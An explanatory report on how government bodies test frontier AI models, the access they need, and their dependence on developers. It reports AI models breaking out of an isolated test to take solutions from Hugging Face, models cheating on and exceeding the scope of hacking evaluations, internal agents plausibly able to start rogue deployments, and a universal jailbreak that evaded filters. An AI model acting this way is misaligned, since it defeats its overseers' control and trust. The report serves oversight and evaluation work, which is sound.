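# How governments test frontier AI models, and how far they depend on the companies that build them

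## Who tests frontier models for governments

Since late 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test the most capable artificial intelligence models, often before their release. The testers look mainly for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. They also check whether a model's protections against misuse hold up, and whether people can keep the model under control when it acts on its own. The main examples are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office. None of these bodies builds frontier models, so they depend on private companies for the models and for much of the information needed to test them.

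### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A tester can measure a program that reads X-rays against that one job, but a frontier model writes software, answers questions about chemistry and carries out long tasks on a computer, so no list of tests covers everything it might do. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, draws the same contrast with conventional tools. It also notes that most of the leading models come from firms with headquarters in the United States and China, outside the reach of British law.

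Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs come close to what they want. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, study its internals or train it further. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Others, many of them Chinese, publish the weights. The committee warned that these open-weight models are easy to adopt and hard to control after release, since nobody can recall the copies.

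Safeguards are measures meant to keep people from using a model to do harm. Developers train some of them into the model's weights, so that it refuses certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers or monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. Safeguards usually restrict access to an ability without removing it. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and a determined user may find a wording that gets past the refusal.

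### Evaluation, audit and regulation

An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards hold it back. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper for what is now AISI, set out four areas for such tests: abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards and security, and behaviour that might lead to a loss of human control. Much of the work in testing an ability is elicitation, which means getting a model to show all it can do through better prompts, extra tools, repeated attempts or further training. An evaluation's result therefore depends partly on the tester's skill and care.

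An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or of its compliance with rules. For example, if a developer announced that it had tested a model and found it gave little help with biological weapons, an auditor would check whether the tests took place, whether they were good enough to support the announcement, and whether the company acted on the results. The auditor might run new evaluations, read internal documents, and interview staff.

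A regulator is a public body with the power to set or enforce legal requirements. An evaluator can conclude that a model is dangerous but have no power to delay its release. In other industries, one agency often handles both testing and regulation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, draws a comparison with the US road safety agency, which crashes vehicles into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. The British and American governments gave AI testing to bodies that cannot set legal requirements.

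The department's 2023 paper gave several reasons for governments to test models that developers already test themselves. Most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the leading companies, there was no common standard of quality, and outsiders could not verify the results. A public body would be free of commercial pressure, and some tests touching on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

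The complaint about verification continued in September 2026, when the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argued that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because CAISI alone had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. However, some of those evaluations covered unreleased models, and the public cannot check a developer's claims against government results that are not published.

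### The three public bodies

The UK government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce, and changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that the stated reason was a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* records the move.

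AISI cannot compel a developer to do anything. Under its founding paper, it is not a regulator, is not responsible for release decisions, and does not certify models as "safe". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or hear about incidents, and does not oblige a company to act when it disagrees with AISI's assessment. The law may change. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government tabled a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. The committee's November 2026 report still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law.

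The Biden administration announced CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Most documents about the centre use the earlier abbreviation, CAISI. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency, but ABC News reported in November 2026 that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office as well.

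NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. Its tasks also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual duty for a body that tests the products. In June 2026 CAISI had no statute of its own. A bill to write it into law had got as far as committee approval, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

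*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the wider administration could not simply order developers to submit their models either, and proposes a voluntary route through CAISI and the federal cybersecurity agency. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, however, argues that the administration's unpublished framework for frontier models is voluntary in name only, so a developer may feel pressure that CAISI itself has no power to apply.

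The AI Office is the only regulator among the three. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created it within the Commission's digital department, where it remains. Its main job is to supervise general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Under the founding decision, it must also support the uptake of AI and the competitiveness of the European economy so, like CAISI, it has duties to help the industry as well as oversee it. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the legal powers formally belong to the Commission. The Office exercises them in practice.

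Those powers are recent. The Commission announced that enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models would begin on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The relevant provision allows the Office to evaluate a model and the Commission to request access to it, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It must also either lack enough information from the documents it has gathered to determine whether the developer is complying, or be investigating a risk serious enough to count as systemic across the Union. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw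 or recall a model (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026).

### Access, information and expertise

A government evaluator may lack the access, information or expertise that a developer has. Access means having the right version of the model at the right time. Information includes how the developer trained the model and what it found in its own tests. Expertise means having people who know how such systems work and how to test them. Each shortage can ruin a result in a different way.

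To find out whether a new model would help a criminal of modest skill break into a company's network, a government's evaluators might build a practice network with known weaknesses, connect the model to ordinary hacking tools and measure how far it gets towards a hidden file.

If the developer supplies only the customer version, the model may refuse most of the evaluators' tasks, and filters may block the rest. The resulting low score reflects the safeguards and is little guide to what a criminal could do after bypassing them or stealing the weights. This is why developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST reports. Evaluators also need the customer version to measure how much protection the safeguards add. If testing starts a month after release, evaluators can warn defenders only about capabilities that attackers already have.

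Evaluators who receive a version without safeguards, but learn nothing else about it, can misjudge its ability. They may stop a test after two hours and report too little ability, not knowing that the developer's own team got much further by letting the model work for two days. They may also report too much. If the training data contained solutions to very similar exercises, the model may have reproduced one from memory, and the score will exaggerate what it could do against an unfamiliar network. The evaluators may not know whether the version they are testing is the one that will go on sale.

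A team with full access and extensive documentation can still get a test wrong if it lacks skill. A fault in the practice network may block the only route to the file, and a team with no background in computer security may blame the model for a problem that a specialist would probably spot. A team new to elicitation might try a single plain instruction and give up, when the model would have succeeded with better tools. Either mistake produces a false negative, a test that reports no dangerous ability when the model has it. The British government saw this danger from the start, and the 2023 paper named evaluators' underestimation of models as a research problem for the new institute.

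An institution can be short of one of the three and not another. The AI Office has the strongest legal claim to access, but Christoph judges that it has far too few resources for its task and that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. AISI has a much stronger technical reputation but no legal right to access. Information is probably the hardest of the three to obtain by order, because evaluators have to know that something exists before they can ask for it.

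### What cooperation gives and what it costs

Governments can test a model better when its developer cooperates. The developer can supply a version without safeguards and enough computing capacity for long experiments. An engineer who helped train the model may explain in ten minutes an odd result that would take outsiders a week to understand. The AI Security Institute says its close work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches" and the chance to support their safety decisions. Developers also benefit, because they learn about weaknesses while they can still fix them. They may also gain from secret government knowledge about weapons or methods of attack that no company could lawfully collect for itself. CAISI's agreements provide for testing in classified settings, which suggests that both sides see value in that exchange.

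But where no law requires access, the developer decides whether evaluators see a model at all, which version they get and for how long. A public body that hopes to test the next model therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. It might drop an awkward test or tone down a report without anyone having threatened it. This incentive does not prove that any of the three bodies has changed a finding. Critics in the ABC News story fear that political direction from the White House could lead CAISI to alter or mute its results in deference to the industry, but the story includes no example of an altered result. Others told the same reporter that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

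An evaluator that relies on developers' goodwill can also lose access because of a third party. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI lost access to new models for 17 days in autumn 2026, after the White House asked developers to hold them back until US agencies had finished their own reviews. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with the developers and the US government.

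Legal powers make governments less dependent on the company, but they still need its help. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the same access that a developer's employees have and have the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. But before requesting access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards, and much of what the Office learns at that stage will be the developer's own account of its model.

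## What access to ask for, and why before release

A government evaluator testing a new model has to decide which version to ask for, what else it needs from the developer, and when it needs them. Evaluators have aimed to do much of their testing so far in the weeks before a public release. Some arguments for this timing are stronger than others, and one of them supports getting a better version of the model, regardless of when the testing happens.

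### Reasons to test before release

A developer can still change a model before releasing it. From May 2025, AISI spent several months attacking the safeguards against biological misuse that OpenAI was preparing for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer for the user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a cycle in which AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and AISI tried again, with meetings about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its filters or correcting how it enforced its policies.

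Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a bigger repair. Government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for many different harmful requests. It encoded the exchange in a way that Anthropic's filters missed. Anthropic restructured the safeguard instead of blocking only that method. A company has more time for such work before a launch than after. But Anthropic says the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, and it does not say when they found this one. Both companies also had an interest in looking cooperative, although UK AISI welcomed their accounts and referred its own readers to them.

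Some faults are easy to fix after release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found two vulnerabilities later, while working on the released product. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, they let an attacker take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day of CAISI's report. For an ordinary software fault in a product that runs on the developer's own servers, a quick way to report problems may matter more than when the test happens. Early testing matters most where a fix would take weeks, or where someone could do grave harm before it arrived.

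Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't fix the copies other people have downloaded. This is the strongest reason for testing before release, but it applies only to open-weight models, which have so far trailed the best closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. An evaluator that has tested the closed models will therefore usually have seen a similar level of ability before anyone can download it. This gives evaluators useful warning, but less than before, and anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards.

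Some developers release a model in stages, which gives testers a little time even without a private arrangement. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the most recent frontier models at hacking. Eleven days is enough for a preliminary finding like this, but it would be very little time to investigate a worrying result and persuade the company to hold the weights back.

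Another common argument is that public versions hide abilities behind safeguards. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, gives an example. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, but only Mythos, which Anthropic reserves for selected US organisations, will do certain sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. A tester with a Fable account would learn much more about the safeguards than about the abilities behind them. Safeguards are also getting harder to bypass. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of request, although AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

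However, this argument concerns which version of the model testers get, and the developer could just as well provide a reduced-safeguard version a month after launch. It favours early testing only when someone could use the result to change the release. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. As Ticong points out, a later test can still find problems, but too late to affect the safeguards at launch.

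### When release is already too late

Developers use new models internally before they sell them. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, describes three ways this can hurt the public. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, or AI agents working inside the company may pursue goals that nobody gave them. A test just before launch does little to reduce these risks. METR calls such tests probably necessary but insufficient, and asks developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

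OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 a group of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and had tried to isolate them from the internet. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages, used it to get online, and took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's production database. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so a rule that starts government testing when a launch approaches would not have covered it.

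A pilot that began in February 2026 showed that companies can give outside testers access to internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable ones, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) adds that the companies supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the pilot's main conclusion, that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without people knowing. A product test just before launch would not have checked for this.

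An evaluator could therefore tie its request to events in development as well as to the launch date. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists several suitable moments, including when a model in training beats the previous best on general tests and, after release, when the developer connects the model to new tools or outsiders find a new way to draw out its abilities. The developer will go on changing the model after a very early test, so the results may not hold for the version customers get. A short early test and a longer one near release would deal with this better than a single test at either point.

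### What public access is good for

Without any special arrangement, an evaluator can test a released model through the same product or API as any customer. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but nothing in between. Black-box tests work regardless of the model's design, are easy to repeat, and examine the system's actual behaviour. That last advantage weakens if a model detects a test and behaves differently.

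Public access is enough to answer many questions about the product itself, such as whether a known jailbreak still works, whether answers differ unfairly between groups of people, or whether a website can hijack an agent. It can also expose habits that appear in ordinary conversation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to carry hidden behaviours and deny them when asked, then had an AI agent look for the behaviours. Using only normal chat, the agent reliably identified flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion. Public access is better still for open-weight models because it includes the weights.

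A customer account limits tests for rare behaviour and dangerous abilities. Its cap on queries may leave too few attempts for a statistically sound result, and the developer may close the account. OpenAI switched off its account bans for AISI. Towards the end of their joint work, AISI could not develop a universal attack without triggering many moderation flags, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned. For a tester using a public account, a ban is some evidence of how strong the safeguards are, but it also ends the test.

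### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for asking for more than black-box access and describes two deeper kinds. With grey-box access, a tester sees some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, a tester sees everything, including the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it handles an input) and the gradients (which indicate how a small change in the system would change the result), and can also fine-tune the model, or train it further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about the model, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results.

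The main argument for deeper access is that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter, and no number of harmless answers can prove that a model has no failures. With gradients, a tester can search systematically for harmful inputs and find strings of apparent gibberish that no person would think of typing. With fine-tuning, a tester can check whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it, because a small number of examples is often enough to bring a hidden ability back. Internal test results let outsiders see what the company has already tried, so they can look elsewhere.

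The paper uses sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show what access to a model's internals might add. Suppose an evaluator worries that a model slants its answers according to the user's politics. A black-box tester can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, but may not pick the questions that would reveal a slant. A white-box tester can check whether the model's activations contain any trace of the user's politics. If there is no trace, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

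The 2024 case was stronger in principle than in practice. Casper and colleagues conceded that methods for reading a model's internals were imperfect and that nobody knew how to apply the most thorough ones to large models. Gradient attacks had also worked best on image systems, because an attacker can change a pixel, but not a word, by a tiny amount.

Evidence from language models came a year later, when Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game". They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged teams to discover it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, while the team with only API access did not. The game is good evidence that deeper access can determine whether an audit succeeds. But only one team was limited to the API, and the successful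 team had both weights and data, so the result does not show which of the two mattered more.

In *AuditBench*, however, the most useful tool was a black-box one. The models tested are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and each has one of 14 behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The investigating agent had ten guesses per run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. Using ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The black-box tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many different openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that was comparatively easy to audit, but made little difference on harder ones. One white-box tool, meant to push the model towards honesty,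 reduced the overall rate to 22.3%.

These results do not contradict the auditing game. The investigator was an AI agent working within a fixed budget, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good evidence from a tool. People with more time might do better. Still, the best black-box tools depend on control over the raw format of a conversation, which a normal chat product does not offer. An evaluator might gain more by asking for that control than for activations it has no good way to read. Both studies also share a weakness that *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out. Researchers planted the behaviours through narrow extra training, and nobody knows whether the same tools would find behaviours that arose naturally.

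### Measuring the value of access

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues compared access with two other things an auditor can ask for, data and computing power. One of the colleagues, Cen, also co-wrote the 2024 argument for black-box access as a minimum. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how far the probe's access extended into a model, how many queries it learned from, and how large it was. They ran every combination 64 times to separate real effects from chance.

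The paper covers three audit tasks:

| | Estimating unfairness | Detecting manipulation | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How large is the gap between the model's average outputs for one group and for another? | Does the reported response really belong to the auditor's input? | Did the model lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
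| Least access | Yes-or-no prediction | Yes-or-no prediction | Text of the reply |
| Deeper access | Raw score, then three hidden layers | Raw score, then three hidden layers | Word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

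For unfairness, the score is the average error of the estimated gap between the groups. More queries cut that error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes of at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access was worth only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is simply the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so a tester who can see the outputs already has the right information and only needs enough of it. In ordinary sampling, with *m* queries per group and a "yes" rate near one half in both, the typical error of the difference is about √(0.25/*m* + 0.25/*m*). That comes to 0.5 with two queries per group and 0.1 with fifty. A view of the model's insides does nothing to shrink it. (The probes could beat this simple estimate, because they had learned from more than a thousand other classifiers.)

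In the manipulation-detection task, the developer cheats by feeding the classifier a different input and passing off the response as the answer to the auditor's query. Goyal and colleagues chose a substitute input that gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence and was otherwise as close as possible to the original. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it had.

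A "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it, so a thousand of them are no more informative than one. The model's layers carry traces of the input, and the probe can detect when those traces don't match the query. The raw score added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, added 0.05. Once the probe had access to the model's internals, more queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

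Together those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even an auditor who could see every layer missed a good deal. The cheating was also fairly simple. The developer swapped the input and then truthfully reported the layers for the substitute. A more determined cheat would invent layers to match the original query. Goyal and colleagues think this is harder than changing an output, but they did not test it.

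The third task used real language models and an existing collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the main test, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times as large raised the score by at most 0.035. From text alone, the score was 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule about access based on one model might be wrong for another.

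With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on lies like those they had trained on but 0.67 on other kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. On one kind they did no better than chance. More training data often made the probes generalize worse, probably because they had learned features specific to one kind of lie. A government team that built a lie detector in the laboratory would have to be very careful about relying on it elsewhere.

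The classifiers in the first two tasks are small, with five input numbers and three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. This size let the researchers train more than a thousand, know the right answer for each, and vary one resource at a time, which no one could do with frontier models. The reasoning behind the results should also apply to larger models, since more queries cannot recover information that the outputs never contained. The specific numbers will not apply, and the experiments don't show that a frontier model needs 100 queries or that its middle layers are useless.

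None of the three tasks measures a dangerous ability, either. The experiments also leave out fine-tuning, training data and versions with fewer safeguards, which may be what a government evaluator wants most. A test of hacking ability probably resembles the fairness task in that a successful attack appears in the outputs, where an evaluator with a cooperative model and enough attempts can observe it. The test becomes more like the manipulation task if the model holds back, or if the developer supplies something other than what it promised.

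### Three levels of access

An evaluator needs precise terms to request access in writing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before.

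| | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries before release, including versions from during training, versions without safety training, raw chain of thought, and filters that testers can switch off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, tools, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
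| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the testers' own data, control over how the model picks its words, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds non-public tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, freer forms of fine-tuning and full access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and the filters' thresholds | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

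AL1 is cheap for the developer and fairly safe, though a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safety training, for example to plan a real cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues expect AL1 to reveal only the more obvious problems, but it already gives evaluators much more access than customers get.

At AL2, testers can use word probabilities to estimate how often a model would do something without sampling it hundreds of times, and fine-tuning gives them a better idea of the most it could do. But the same probabilities can help an outsider work out details of the model's design, and criminals could use a leaked list of successful attacks. AL3 should give the most accurate results, but it carries the greatest risk because someone with access to activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the weights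 on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers can already provide AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic had given AISI and CAISI parts of it, including several versions of their filters and the scores those filters produced. As of January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

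Testing time hardly differs between the levels in the table, but it may be the hardest part of access to get. The 20 business days come from the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes that period as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and another outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, testers can run the tests they already have but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

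Access labels can mislead because researchers define them differently. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box. A developer could promise "grey-box access" in good faith and deliver less than the evaluator expected, so a request should name the functions the evaluator needs.

The sources also differ on whether one kind of access can replace another. Charnock and colleagues say that one kind does not appear to substitute for another, because even full documentation will not expose a hidden trigger in the weights. They add that richer information can partly make up for a short test. Goyal and colleagues found that it depends on the audit. With enough queries, their fairness auditors could do without access to the model's internals, but their manipulation auditors needed that access however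 many queries they had. An evaluator therefore has to know what it is testing for before it can negotiate sensibly over access.

### A one-page access request

Suppose that AISI wants to know whether a new model, here called Model X, could take over a company's computer network without human help, and how much of that ability customers could reach. The request below is invented, and its figures are illustrative. It combines AL1 with most of AL2. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which developers measure use.)

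| Item | Request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | The version planned for release with all safeguards on, and a reduced-safeguard version of the same model. A fixed label for each, and notice of any change. | One version shows what the model can do and the other shows what customers can get it to do. A result may not hold for a version that the developer has since altered. |
| Controls | A separate switch for each filter. Control over the system prompt, the raw text format and the way the model picks its words. Word probabilities, and fine-tuning on AISI's own data. | Testers can find out which safeguard stopped an attack, and try several ways of drawing out the full ability. |
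| Logs | For every attempt: the full transcript, raw chain of thought, commands, filter decisions and number of tokens. | Testers can tell a refusal from a failure, and a real success from a lucky or dishonest one. |
| Query limits | Six billion tokens for each version, up to 10 million in one attempt, and no automatic account bans. | This pays for 20 tasks with 30 long attempts at each. |
| Documents | The developer's own hacking tests, with methods and token budgets. The software that runs the model as an agent. Any hacking exercises in the training data. The design and known weaknesses of the safeguards. | AISI can check whether it has got as much out of the model as the developer did, avoid exercises the model has memorised, and look where nobody has looked yet. |
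| Staff contacts | An engineer who knows the model, a specialist in its safeguards, and a security officer who answers at any hour. | The engineer and the specialist can explain odd results. The security officer can stop a test that goes wrong. |
| Weeks | Three days with an early version before wide internal use. Later, six weeks before release: one to set up, four to test, and one for repairs and retesting. | The early look may catch a danger inside the company. Four weeks match the EU code's 20 business days, and the last week leaves time to act on the findings. |

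Of these requests, the query limit is the one a developer is most likely to find excessive, but testers need to try hard tasks many times, as a patient criminal could. If Model X can complete a hard attack once in ten attempts, a test with one attempt will miss that ability 90% of the time, while a test with thirty independent attempts will miss it about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power of 30). Long attempts matter too, and UK AISI has argued that tests of agents need to account for how much computing the agent uses while it works.

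Detailed logs are worth pressing for because they can reveal cheating that scores hide. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. An evaluator who saw only the scores would count a solution that the model had looked up as a success. Anthropic's experience supports asking for documents as well. It gave government testers the design of its safeguards and a list of known vulnerabilities, and said this helped them focus on valuable targets instead of searching without guidance.

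AISI began a routine hacking test on 25 July 2026. Nine days later, on 3 August, it told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had in some cases gone beyond the scope of the test. A named security officer on each side, with the authority to shut the test down, might shorten such a delay. OpenAI has since called for agreed conditions for stopping such tests and clearer ways to report incidents.

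If the developer objects, AISI could give up fine-tuning first, and then some of the tasks, but not the reduced-safeguard version. The request leaves out activations and gradients because a successful attack is visible without them and four weeks is not long for a team to learn to use them. AISI would have reason to ask for them if Model X did much worse than expected from the developer's tests, or if its chain of thought contained signs that it was failing on purpose.

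## Getting access: agreements, laws and pressure

A government can get a developer to hand over a model by agreement, by political pressure or by law. Britain relies on agreements. The United States also has agreements, but since June 2026 the White House and the Department of Commerce have put pressure on developers as well. The European Union can make legal demands. The table shows, for each route, whether a developer can refuse, what it has to provide and when, and what happens if it refuses.

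| | Agreements (UK and US) | Executive pressure (US) | Legal powers (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | Yes, on paper | No, if it offers the model in the EU and the Commission makes a formal demand |
| What must it provide? | Whatever the two sides have agreed | Access to models with hacking abilities above a classified threshold | Documents, further information and access to the model, including source code |
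| When? | Usually before release, for as long as the developer allows | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | By a deadline that the Commission sets, which need not fall before release |
| What follows a refusal? | No legal penalty | No stated penalty, but the government has shown that it can block a model by other means | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

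### Agreements with developers

AISI's access to models depended at first on a promise. At the British government's summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not yet done so. The promise had no deadline or penalty, and the institute could do little except keep asking.

AISI's position improved a good deal after that. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Reuters that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had anything similar. A minister has reason to present this favourably, and "access" covers very different arrangements. AISI spent months on the safeguards for GPT-5 but had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Narayan also said Britain would look at regulation if the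 voluntary system no longer protected the public well enough, which gives developers that want to avoid a British law some reason to keep cooperating.

CAISI made its first agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, NIST would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release, but the agreements did not provide for any public account of the tests or cover every frontier developer.

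On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the government had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described those two agreements as "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding. A memorandum of understanding records what both sides intend to do, usually without legally binding either, so both the company and the government can sign or change it quickly.

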